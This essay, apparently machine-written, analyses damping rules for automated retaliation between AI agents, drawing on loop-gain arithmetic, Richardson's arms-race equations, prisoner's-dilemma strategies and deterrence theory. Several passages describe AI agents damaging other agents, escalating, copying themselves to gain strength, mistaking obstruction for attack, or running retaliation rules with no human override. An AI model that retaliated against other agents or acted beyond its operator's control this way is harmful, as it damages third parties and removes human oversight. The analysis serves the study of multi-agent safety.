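# Damping rules for automated retaliation between AI agents

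## How an exchange of retaliation grows

A damping rule, fixed in advance, makes an agent's replies smaller, rarer or later than the acts that provoke them. Such rules have become a practical question for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person or organisation with little supervision, usually built around a language model. These agents trade, negotiate, maintain software and defend computer networks, increasingly alongside other agents whose work they can damage. An agent retaliates when it harms another agent in reply to an act it perceives as hostile. When both sides retaliate automatically, each reply can provoke the next, and a small quarrel can grow into a large one that neither side's designers wanted.

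The arithmetic of that growth is easiest to see in a case without hostility. In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes watching the two prices and working out the formulas behind them. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each formula makes commercial sense alone. Eisen supposed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival, and that bordeebook probably had no copy and needed the markup to cover buying one if an order came in. Together the formulas raised the book's price to $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping,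 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen's post appeared on 22 April, according to the bookseller Dan Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*.

This was a feedback loop rather than retaliation, because neither seller harmed the other. A bookseller isn't hurt when a competitor charges more for the same book. But each program's output was the other's input, and the same is true of two agents that answer damage with damage.

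The product of the two ratios determined whether prices rose or fell. It was 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so each full round of repricing raised both prices by roughly 27 percent. Profnath already priced slightly below bordeebook every day, but this barely slowed the rise. To stop it, Profnath would have had to price below about 0.79 (1/1.270589) of bordeebook's price. At 0.75, the product would have been 0.95, and both prices would have fallen by about 5 percent a round. Resetting the prices without changing the formulas would only have delayed the rise. Starting again from $134.97, prices would have passed 23 million dollars again after about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at a round a day.

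### Reply ratio and loop gain

In retaliation, the reply ratio plays the role of a seller's multiplier. It is the size of a reply divided by the size of the act it answers. An agent that suffers $100 worth of damage and inflicts $120 worth in return has a reply ratio of 1.2. The loop gain is the product of the two sides' reply ratios. An exchange grows each round if the loop gain is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Under-reciprocation means replying with less than was received or leaving some hostile acts unanswered. Most damping rules commit an agent to under-reciprocation before any quarrel starts.

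Profnath's case shows why that commitment may not be enough. A reply ratio just under one counts as under-reciprocation, but it won't stop a spiral if the other side's ratio is far enough above one, so the ratio needed depends on the opponent.

Agents may also do some damage of their own accord, whatever they receive. Suppose that in each round side 1 does a fixed amount b₁ of damage plus g₁ times what it last received, and that side 2 follows the same kind of rule with b₂ and g₂. If the exchange settles, the levels of damage x₁ and x₂ must satisfy both rules at once:

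x₁ = b₁ + g₁x₂

x₂ = b₂ + g₂x₁

Putting the second line into the first gives x₁ = b₁ + g₁b₂ + g₁g₂x₁, and collecting the terms in x₁ gives

x₁ = (b₁ + g₁b₂) / (1 − g₁g₂)

The term g₁g₂ is the loop gain. When it is below one, the exchange reaches this level from any starting point, because every full round multiplies the remaining distance by g₁g₂. When it is one or more and the fixed amounts are positive, no level of damage satisfies both rules, and the exchange grows without limit. (At exactly one it grows by a constant amount per round. Above one it compounds, as the book prices did.)

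In this example, both fixed amounts are 1, and side 2 is an aggressive agent that answers every unit of damage with 1.5 units. Side 1 can choose its own ratio.

| Side 1's reply ratio | Loop gain | Damage side 1 does per round | Damage side 1 receives per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.05 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 16 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

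Side 1 can end the spiral alone by keeping its ratio below two thirds. If it goes only slightly below, it still takes heavy damage, such as 25 units a round at a loop gain of 0.9. It always receives more than it gives, which its owner may resent, but the gap narrows as its ratio falls. This assumes that side 2's ratio stays at 1.5 whatever side 1 does. If side 2 responds to restraint by attacking harder, the table is wrong, and much of the disagreement about damping rules is over whether opponents behave that way.

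### Richardson's arms races

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson gave arms races the same structure in 1919. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give his equations as dx/dt = ky − αx + G and dy/dt = lx − βy + H, where x and y are two nations' levels of arms. Each nation arms faster the more the other has (k and l), slows under the fatigue and expense of its own arms (α and β), and has a standing grievance (G and H) that is negative if the nation is content. The two levels settle to a stable balance if αβ > kl and move away from it if αβ < kl. Dividing by αβ turns the stability condition into (k/α)(l/β) < 1. The left side is the loop gain, with k/α as the first nation's reply ratio, and the balance point is the formula above with G/α and H/β as the fixed amounts.

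Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase grew from £5.6 million to £50.3 million, and the increases fell close to a straight line when plotted against total spending. He interpreted the line as showing a tipping point at about £195 million, the level of spending that goodwill between the two alliances would have offset. Spending in 1909 was already slightly above that level. He also concluded that people often mistake defensiveness (a high k or l) for aggressive intent (a high G or H). Even two contented nations can enter an arms race if the loop's gain is above one.

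This line is fitted to four points, and later evidence counts against it. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that budgets can grow exponentially for domestic reasons, without either side reacting to the other, and that most surveys of the statistical work find limited support for stable equations of this type. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, used event data from the Ethiopian-Eritrean war of 1998 to 2000 to test a version that replaces arms with hostility. An important prediction failed, and they judged the equations to be of limited use for modelling escalation.

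It is unclear how much this matters for AI agents. Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments do sometimes stop to think, but the booksellers' programs applied their two ratios without reconsidering, and Eisen saw the ratios hold perfectly for a week. An agent built on a language model falls somewhere between the two. It can reconsider, and it has no fixed multiplier written into it, so a researcher has to measure its reply ratio. The linear model is probably most useful for showing which changes push an exchange towards growth and which towards calm. It is poor at forecasting how far a given quarrel will go.

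One of its lessons still holds in a variant that Beckmann and colleagues worked through, where each side reacts to changes in the other's hostility instead of its level. In that variant, the exchange returns to normal if both sides answer an escalation with a smaller one, and a side with a low reply ratio can make up for an aggressive opponent.

Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair is stable. Suppose three agents each answer damage from either of the others by sending 0.6 of what they received to both, as an agent that cannot tell its attackers apart might do. The loop gain between any two is 0.36, which is below one. But each agent receives damage from two sources, so it sends each opponent 1.2 times what a typical opponent sent it, and the exchange grows. With n such agents, the ratio must be below 1/(n − 1) for the exchange to die out, which is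 0.1 for eleven agents.

Damping rules can also delay replies, but the mathematics supports this less. In the round-by-round model, a delay lengthens each round without changing the loop gain, so a spiral might take a day instead of an hour. Faria and Martynyuk (2026) show in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* that delay can even do harm. In the version they study, a nation's reaction to its rival and its restraint over its own arms both rely on old information. The condition αβ > kl is then no longer enough for stability, and the delay must also be shorter than a certain threshold. For two identical nations, the threshold is π/(2(α + k)), so with α = 1 and k = 0.5 per year, it is a little over one year. If the delay is longer, the two nations' arms levels oscillate more and more widely around the balance point. Faria and Martynyuk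 found that an earlier calculation had put the threshold three times too high.

The result depends on delays in both self-restraint and the reply. It is a stronger reason to worry about agents that are slow to notice what they themselves have done than to object to a pause before striking back. Still, a pause needs a purpose, such as giving somebody time to find out what happened or to step in.

### Acts that are either hostile or not

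Many hostile acts are effectively all-or-nothing. For example, an agent either locks another out of an account or doesn't. The standard model for exchanges of such acts comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each scores 3. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, states the general conditions. Defecting alone must have the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. The reward for mutual cooperation (3 here) must also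 exceed the average of the highest and lowest payoffs (2.5 here), so that the players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. A move can then reward or punish the other player's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, and cooperation can become worthwhile. The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Because it answers each defection with exactly one defection, its reply ratio in the linear model is one. Two tit-for-tat players therefore have a loop gain of one, which is the boundary between retaliation that grows and retaliation that dies out.

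That edge is harmless without noise, meaning any difference between the act an agent intended and the act carried out or perceived. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) study a noisy version of the game in which an accident changes a player's move with a small probability, the noise level. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Bob, are cooperating and a fault turns one of Ann's moves into a defection. Ann scores 5 and Bob 0. In the next round Bob copies the defection while Ann copies Bob's earlier cooperation, so the scores reverse. Without another accident, they take turns defecting forever and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. Each retaliation stays the same size because a defection cannot get bigger, so a damping rule for such acts has to make replies rarer.

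### Three causes of a spiral

The simplest cause of growth is replies that are too large. If the two sides' reply ratios multiply to more than one, the exchange grows even when both sides interpret every act correctly and know who did it. Only changing at least one of the ratios removes this cause.

An exchange can also grow because agents misread each other's intentions. Boulding observed in *National images and international systems* (1959) that a nation in Richardson's models reacts to its image of the other's hostility, not to the real hostility. If two agents both mean to reply in equal measure but perceive every blow as 30 percent heavier than it was, each has a true reply ratio of 1.3 and the loop gain is 1.69, yet each sincerely regards itself as the fair one. Someone who saw only the record of damage could not distinguish them from agents that over-reply deliberately. Misreading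 can also start a fight when there was no attack. An agent that mistakes an innocent obstruction for an attack, as Claude agents sharing a computer did in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), adds to the fixed amount b in the linear model, and lowering the reply ratio does not reduce b. The direct remedy is better attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack and whether it was intentional.

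An exchange can start by accident, without bad judgement or excess. A command goes to the wrong machine and does real damage, and the victim measures the damage correctly and replies in proportion. The loop gain then determines how the exchange develops. Suppose the accident does 10 units of damage and neither side is otherwise hostile. If both sides reply at a ratio of one, they trade blows of 10 units indefinitely. If both reply at 0.8, the blows shrink and the total damage, including the original accident, is 50 units. At 0.5, the total is 20. Damping looks best in this case because nobody had decided to attack, so there was nothing for a reply to deter.

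An agent that has been harmed usually does not know whether the harm was accidental or deliberate. Punishing an accident starts a cycle of retaliation, but an agent that always forgives a deliberate attacker scores 0 in every round of the prisoner's dilemma while the attacker scores 5.

### The question and five answers

Proposals differ on whether an AI agent should deliberately return less than it receives. Some would have the agent answer every attack in full, because an attacker that expects full retaliation has less reason to begin. Others would have it forgive some attacks, at a rate fixed in advance, so that accidental feuds die out while a persistent attacker still faces retaliation most of the time. Under GRIT, the psychologist Charles Osgood's plan for easing tension between hostile states, one side announces small concessions and carries them out unilaterally, while keeping the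 ability to retaliate. A fourth proposal leaves the agents' own rules unchanged and relies on a circuit breaker, a limit enforced from outside that halts or slows the exchange, as a trading venue's automatic pause did in the Flash Crash of 2010. The strictest proposal forbids automated counter-attacks, so that an agent may block, repair and report, but only a human may decide to strike back.

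## The case for answering in full

Restraint can calm an accidental quarrel but make a deliberate attack profitable. A restrained victim can end a spiral alone even if the aggressor has a reply ratio of 1.5, but this assumes that the aggressor behaves the same way whatever the victim does. People who favour answering in full dispute that assumption, because somebody built or deployed the aggressor with some expectation of what attacking would cost. Suppose an attack does $100 of damage and gains the attacker $60. If the victim matches the attack, it does $100 of damage in return and the attacker ends up $40 worse off. If the victim has a reply ratio of 0.5, it does only $50 of damage, so the attacker gains $10 and can profit again by repeating the attack.

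In one version of this position, an agent should return exactly what it received, and in the other, it should return more, or at least be ready to.

### Matching

The best-known evidence for matching comes from two tournaments in which computer programs played the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the first, the political scientist Robert Axelrod had each program play 200 rounds against every other. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, was the simplest of the 14 entries and finished with the highest total score. It also won the second tournament, which had 63 entries. Axelrod then simulated 1,000 generations of the second field, in which each program's share of the population depended on its score in the previous generation, and tit-for-tat became the most common program.

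In *The Evolution of Co-operation* (1984), Axelrod attributed this success to four properties. Tit-for-tat is nice: it never defects first, which keeps it out of unnecessary trouble. It is retaliatory, so an opponent that tries defecting has little reason to persist. It is forgiving, because it returns to cooperating as soon as the opponent does. It is also clear, so an opponent can work out what it is doing and adapt. A damping rule weakens some of these properties. An agent that leaves some defections unanswered is less retaliatory, and if it picks them at random, it is also less clear.

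Tit-for-tat won the tournaments without outscoring any opponent in a match. It can't outscore an opponent because it defects only after the opponent has, so each round it wins 5–0 makes up for an earlier one it lost 0–5. For the same reason, an opponent can never finish more than 5 points ahead, however long the match. A program that defects in all 200 rounds exploits tit-for-tat only in the first and beats it by 204 points to 199. If the program had cooperated throughout, both would have scored 600, so defecting left it 396 points worse off.

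More subtle exploitation also fails against an agent that answers every defection. An opponent that defects every other round alternates between 5 and 0 points, for an average of 2.5, when steady cooperation would have earned it 3. A slightly more lenient agent, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, never punishes this opponent. The opponent then averages 4 points a round, more than it would earn by cooperating, while the agent averages 1.5.

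Matching deters defection only if the two sides are likely enough to meet again. Let w be the probability that another round follows the present one. Against tit-for-tat, permanent cooperation earns 3/(1 − w) in expectation. Permanent defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 5 + w/(1 − w), and cooperation beats that when w is above one half. Defecting every other round earns 5/(1 − w²), and cooperation beats that only when w is above two thirds. So with these payoffs, matching deters an opponent that thinks the chance of meeting the same agent again is above two thirds. That chance is probably much higher for two companies' purchasing agents, but it may be lower for an attacker that can come back under a new name.

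Equal replies are also easy to justify. The attacker's act sets the size of the reply, so the victim need not defend a formula to its owner, a court or the other side. In his first defence budget message, in 1961, President Kennedy stressed keeping the response in proportion to the provocation even in war. Equal replies have a strategic advantage too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that if a threat has vague limits, the threatened party will realise that both sides will want to interpret them leniently when the time comes, and will discount the threat. A rule of returning exactly what was received leaves little to interpret.

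Schelling also recommended breaking a large threat into many small ones. If a man means to kick a dog, for example, the threat should be a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Small punishments are easier to believe in because the threatener loses little by carrying them out, and the first few show that the rest will follow. Matching does this automatically, since a small attack gets a small reply. Agents that deal with each other hundreds of times a day might learn within minutes that further attacks will be punished too.

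### Threats that nobody has to carry out

The argument for retaliating harder than one was hit starts from a difference between promises and threats. A promise has to be kept when it works, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. As Schelling put it, "A successful threat is one that is not carried out." Promising more than necessary is therefore wasteful, but threatening more than necessary is merely superfluous if the threat works.

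Deterrence is probably the strongest objection to judging agents by their loop gain. The loop gain describes how an attack grows once it has begun. In the linear model, if neither side does any unprovoked damage, the damage stays at zero whatever the reply ratios are. If everyone knows that an agent would return three times the damage it receives, it may never have to retaliate, and it could do the least damage of any agent on the network. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* makes the general point that the power to hurt, unlike brute force, works best when held in reserve.

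A threat to retaliate is hard to make believable. Once an attack has happened, carrying out the threat usually leaves the victim worse off and repairs nothing. An attacker who sees this will expect the victim to reconsider. Schelling's answer, in *The Art of Commitment*, is to give up the choice of whether to retaliate. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and the enemy must plan for that. The 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it impossible for the United States to stay out. The Soviet Union then had to decide whether to start a war that neither side wanted.

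Governments find it hard to make a threat of automatic retaliation believable. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Thomas Schelling thought the performance might have had some effect, but doubted that the American government should copy it, because the Soviets would always suspect that a responsible government would find a reason at the last moment to give them another chance.

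Software has less of this problem. A developer can write a retaliation rule into a program, publish the code and leave out any override, which is about as firm a commitment as anyone could make. An agent built on a language model is less convincing, since it can reconsider and an opponent can try to persuade it not to retaliate. The drawback of leaving out the override is that nobody can call off a retaliation that turns out to be a mistake.

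Schelling adds that an attack not worth answering for its own sake may be worth answering because others are watching. The United States defended places of little value to it partly because retreating from one would have made its threats about the others less believable. An agent that deals with thousands of others could be in the same position. If its record is public, forgiving one attack might invite a hundred more, and the harm from those should be weighed against the harm from a feud. But Schelling also thought that a country that solemnly committed itself to defending every small piece of the world would weaken its commitments.

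### Escalation dominance

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and a founder of the Hudson Institute, was more interested in what happens after the first blow. His *On Escalation* (1965) arranges conflict between nuclear powers as a ladder with 44 rungs, from minor crises to all-out war. In a typical dispute, he observed, either side could win by increasing its effort if the other did not do the same. In passages that the Hudson Institute has collected from his books, Kahn argues that people usually stop climbing out of "fear that the other side may react, indeed overreact", rather than because of the burden of the next rung itself.

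Escalation dominance is Kahn's name for an advantage in this contest. *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy* (Miles, 2018) quotes the original definition, a capacity "to enjoy marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". A side has this advantage if it is able and willing to fight at a level the other side will not risk. An opponent that could win at the present level gains nothing by doing so if the next step up leads to certain defeat. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable in the 1980s*, published posthumously in 1984, Kahn called for enough American strength that Soviet leaders would always prefer conciliation to further escalation. Applied to AI agents, this means the stronger agent doesn't need a damping rule, because the weaker one will stop first.

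Miles, who worked on deterrence policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, points out that two adversaries cannot both have escalation dominance. He considered it a workable strategy for the United States against North Korea but unrealistic against Russia or China, which have the resources to compete. When both sides can compete, pursuing dominance may stabilize a particular crisis but fuel an arms race in the longer run. Even a clearly superior side may not get its way, because the weaker side can gamble that its opponent will give in rather than accept the losses that winning would involve.

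Morgan, Mueller and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US Air Force, are more doubtful still. In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) they write that true escalation dominance is rarely attainable, because even a much weaker enemy usually finds some way to raise the stakes, such as irregular warfare or using its citizens as human shields. Dominance also deters only as far as the enemy recognises it. They think NATO came close to it in its 1999 air campaign against Serbia, but Serbian leaders accepted this only gradually, after their air defences, NATO's bombing errors and their hopes of outside help had all failed to weaken the alliance.

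Two AI agents from competing companies are likely to be closely matched, since they may run on similar models with similar budgets. If both developers aim for dominance and set a reply ratio of 1.5, the loop gain is 2.25. After an accident that does 10 units of damage, the tenth reply does about 577 units. Neither agent has a reason to stop before then, because each was built to expect the other to stop.

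### Does aggression deter?

A number of laboratory studies have found that people back down from aggressive partners, but studies outside the laboratory tend to find that aggressive people are attacked more than others. Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior*, suggested that the difference might lie in how easily the target can become more dangerous. Most laboratory experiments fix each player's strength in advance, but in the real world a loser can get a gun. They cite a dispute in Corsica in the 1850s, in which a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then with a knife, and lost both weapons. He borrowed a rifle, came back and shot the larger man dead.

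To test this, they ran two experiments in which undergraduates competed for 50 points in each of 35 rounds. Participants chose whether to challenge their partner or defer. A lone challenger took all 50 points, and two players who both deferred got 15 each. If both challenged, they fought, and the winner gained 50 points while the loser lost 100. Participants could also pay to arm themselves for the round, which Benard and colleagues call "escalating". The instructions gave an armed player a 75 percent chance of beating an unarmed one, and each player a 50 percent chance if both or neither were armed.

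The participants thought they were playing one another, but a computer played all the partners. Two of the five partners always challenged, two always deferred and one did some of each. Before each decision, the screen showed whether the current partner had challenged the participant the last time they met, and how often that partner had armed itself in the last five rounds.

The experiments varied the price of arming. In the first, which kept 109 people for analysis, arming cost 75 points in half of the design and 25 in the other half. The 75-point price was more than the whole prize, so even a winner lost points. The second experiment, with 83 people, compared prices of 25 and 10 points.

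Benard and colleagues predicted that people would challenge aggressive partners less than deferential ones when arming was expensive enough, and the reverse when it was cheap enough, because people would retaliate. They had intended 25 points as the cheap condition, but when no reversal appeared there, they added the 10-point condition. They recognised beforehand that cheaper arms might free people to retaliate, or might lead them to assume that an aggressive partner had armed too.

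| Price of arming | Experiment | Chance of challenging a partner who had deferred | Chance of challenging a partner who had challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 points (high) | First | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 25 points (medium) | First | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 25 points (medium) | Second | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10 points (low) | Second | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Aggression deterred challenges at the high price, as predicted. At the medium price it made no statistically reliable difference in either experiment. At the low price it deterred challenges about as much as at the high price, although it was predicted to provoke them. In all four comparisons, people were no more likely to challenge a partner who had challenged them than one who had not. This supports answering in full, because a tendency to hit back regardless of price would have raised the numbers in the right-hand column.

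The low-price result is weaker support for answering in full than it looks. When Benard and colleagues examined it further, the gap seemed to come from more attacks on deferential partners rather than fewer on aggressive ones. As arming got cheaper in the second experiment, the chance of challenging an aggressive partner rose from 0.55 to 0.70. Aggressive players were still safer than deferential ones, but both faced more attacks.

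Deterrence was also far from complete. Participants lost 25 points on average in an even fight and nothing by deferring, so they had little reason to challenge a partner who was likely to challenge back. They still did so about half the time or more in every condition.

A visible record of being armed had a more consistent effect. The odds that a participant would challenge a partner fell by 39 percent in the first experiment, and by about a third in the second, for each additional round of the last five in which the partner had armed itself. The price of arming did not significantly change this effect. If the effect carries over to software, an agent might get much of its protection by showing that it could retaliate, without retaliating in full.

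It's hard to say what the experiments imply for retaliation. The aggressive partners challenged everyone, provoked or not, and the deferential ones put up with anything. No partner played tit-for-tat or attacked only after being attacked. The computer's choices did not depend on what participants did, so the experiments measured the protection aggression provides but could not produce a spiral, which is aggression's main drawback.

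Which condition an AI agent resembles depends largely on what its operator lets it do. An agent confined to one account with fixed permissions can't make itself more dangerous, which puts it at or beyond the high-cost end. An agent that can rent computing power, start copies of itself or pick up new tools for a small fraction of what is at stake is closer to the 10-point condition. The medium condition, where arming costs half the prize, might fit an agent that has to buy access to a system before it can do any damage there. Most agents that could carry on a serious feud are probably in the 10-point condition, since copying software costs so little. People in that condition were more cautious with aggressive partners, but they attacked everybody most of the time, which an operator would not want. They were also students playing for points. Simulated nuclear crises between language models,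 such as Kenneth Payne's, are a closer test of how AI agents respond to threats.

### What has to go right

Matching and replying harder both depend on each side reading the other's acts correctly. The programs in Axelrod's tournaments read every move correctly, and tit-for-tat does much worse under noise. Real opponents often misread each other even when they can see clearly what happened. In NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target for purely practical reasons. According to Morgan and colleagues at RAND, Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took the new weapon as a major escalation. An agent that switches tools in the middle of a dispute could easily give the same impression, and its opponent may treat an intended match as an escalation that needs an answer.

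The other side must also understand the threat before it acts. In 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River, China tried to warn that it would fight rather than let them occupy the whole country. The Americans missed the warning, misunderstood it or did not believe it. Schelling was sure that they would not have left their forces so exposed if they had received it correctly. An AI agent's retaliation policy deters nobody if it sits in documentation that other agents never read. (It does little, either, against an attacker that expects to stay anonymous.)

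Finally, the other side has to be able to stop. Schelling wrote that a threat is useless against someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. Some automated agents are in roughly that position. A program that answers every blocked request with more requests cannot give in. An agent working overnight on instructions to finish a task no matter what may understand the threat and still carry on, while the person who could change its instructions is asleep.

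In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling worked out how such failures affect the best size of threat. An attacker gets 0 if it holds back, 1 if it attacks and the victim lets it pass, and −X if it attacks and the victim carries out its threat. The victim gets 1 if there is no attack, 0 if it lets an attack pass, and −Y if it carries out the threat. The victim commits to a probability π of carrying out the threat. The threat fails with probability P, whatever π is, because the attacker misunderstood it, could not comply or had other motives.

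An attacker that does respond to threats will hold back if attacking is worth less than nothing to it:

(1 − π) − πX < 0, which means π > 1/(1 + X)

The threat is then worth this much to the victim:

(1 − P) − PπY

Raising π above the minimum adds nothing to the first term and makes the second worse, so the best threat is the smallest that still deters. Suppose X is 4 and Y is 12, so π has to be above 0.2, and one threat in ten fails. A threat that the victim will certainly carry out is then worth 0.9 − 1.2, or −0.3, which is worse than making no threat. A threat to reply a quarter of the time is worth 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6. The certain threat is worth making only if it fails less than about one time in thirteen.

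Schelling noted that π can also stand for the size of the reply, as a fraction of the most the victim could do. He got a similar result for threats carried out by accident, assuming that a watchdog more willing to bite burglars is also more willing to bite innocent passers-by. This gives a reason to keep threats no larger than deterrence requires, though that may still be more than the damage the victim received. An attacker that gains $60 by doing $100 of damage has no reason to attack if it expects a reply ratio above 0.6. If it gains $150 from the same damage, the ratio has to be above 1.5, because a reply that only matched the damage would leave it $50 ahead.

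## The case for forgiving some attacks

Matching relies on every act arriving as the agent intended. When acts go wrong, even rarely, two agents that match each other lose much of what they could have earned by cooperating.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, and each move has a 1 percent chance of coming out as its opposite. About once in 50 rounds one of them slips, and they start taking turns to defect. This lasts until the next slip, about 50 rounds later, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting every round. A slip during mutual defection starts the alternation again. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, which are worth 3, 5, 0 and 1 points to a player. Each player therefore averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

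A lower error rate doesn't change this average. At one slip in 10,000 moves, peace and feuds both last about 5,000 rounds instead of 50. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that over a long series of encounters, tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels. At the lower error rate, a pair that meets only 200 times has about a 4 percent chance of a slip, but the chance is much higher for agents that deal with each other thousands of times a day.

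Molander's remedy was to mix tit-for-tat with some unconditional cooperation. The resulting strategy, generous tit-for-tat, always answers cooperation with cooperation and answers a defection with cooperation at a fixed probability, q. Its average reply ratio is 1 − q, so if both players forgive a third of defections, the loop gain is 4/9. An accidental defection then leads to two more on average before the retaliation stops.

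### How much forgiveness is safe

The limit on q depends on what a calculating opponent could gain by defecting. Suppose a cooperating opponent defects once, then resumes cooperating. The defection earns it 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the opponent scores 0 instead of 3. Its expected loss is 3(1 − q), which is at least 2 as long as q is no more than 1/3.

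An opponent that defects in every round scores 5 when the generous player forgives it and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. This is below 3 when q is below 1/2, so the occasional defector puts a tighter limit on q.

More elaborate plans do no better. Generous tit-for-tat looks only at the opponent's last move, so in a long game without noise the opponent's best plan is always to cooperate, to defect every other round or to defect every round. Its average scores are:

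| Probability of forgiveness, q | Always cooperate | Defect every other round | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

For other payoffs, let T be the score for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Molander's limit, which the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later used to define generous tit-for-tat:

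q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With the usual payoffs, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2. The encyclopedia gives the answer as 25 percent, but its formula gives a third. In the first term, an attacker gains T − R from one defection and loses R − S from one retaliation. The average reply ratio must therefore be at least the gain divided by the loss, as it was for attacks measured in dollars.

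Forgiveness at this rate recovers nearly all of the loss from noise. With 1 percent errors and q = 1/3, a player cooperates with probability 0.99 after its opponent cooperates and about 0.337 after its opponent defects. If c is the long-run share of cooperative moves, then c = 0.99c + 0.337(1 − c), so c is about 0.97. Each player's average score is 3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)², or about 2.97.

Much smaller amounts of forgiveness also work well. The average is 2.95 at q = 0.2 and 2.91 at q = 0.1. Since a single defection breaks even at q = 1/3, an operator that is unsure of the payoffs should probably choose a lower q. At q = 0.2, an opponent that defects once loses 0.4 points more than it gains, and the operator gives up only 0.02 points a round.

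Forgiveness works even if only one player forgives, which matters because an operator usually controls only one of the two agents. If one player forgives a third of defections and the other plays strict tit-for-tat, again with 1 percent errors, the forgiving player averages 2.92 points a round and the strict one 2.97. The forgiving player would average only 2.25 if it also played strict tit-for-tat. Against an opponent that never cooperates, forgiving does worse than strict tit-for-tat, averaging 0.67 points a round instead of 1.

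### Forgiveness in a mixed population

In 1991 Nowak and Sigmund tested whether selection would lead a population to this rule. They simulated 100 strategies, each defined by its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and its probability of cooperating after a defection. No probability could be exactly 0 or 1, which allowed for errors. Each strategy's share of the population then grew or shrank according to its score.

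Most runs ended in constant defection. The outcome changed when Nowak and Sigmund had 1 percent of the starting population play a strategy very close to tit-for-tat. By their account in Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, defectors dominated for about 100 generations, until they had nearly wiped out the players they could exploit. The strict retaliators then spread, but they lost ground to more forgiving players because they kept retaliating against each other after errors. By about 300 generations, a strategy that forgave roughly one defection in three had taken over. Sigmund compared tit-for-tat to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out.

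This suggests that strict and forgiving rules suit different conditions. When persistent attackers are common, other agents have to make attacking a losing strategy before generosity can succeed. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) supports this pattern with a proof for a simplified population of constant defectors, near-tit-for-tat players and generous players. But *Reactive Strategies* (Júnior, da Silva and Wardil, 2014) found that defection wins unless the number of available strategies is small enough for the generous strategy to win. The result also depends on which version of the population equations the modeller uses.

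Nowak and Sigmund revised their view when they let strategies take account of their own last move. After ten million generations, 90 percent of the runs had reached steady cooperation, but often under a different rule. *The Social Life of Automata* (Sigmund, 1998) calls this rule win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation. But a constant defector can exploit Pavlov every second round, averaging (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points, the same as it would earn by cooperating. Pavlov also keeps defecting against a partner that never retaliates, which makes it an awkward model for an agent meant to show restraint.

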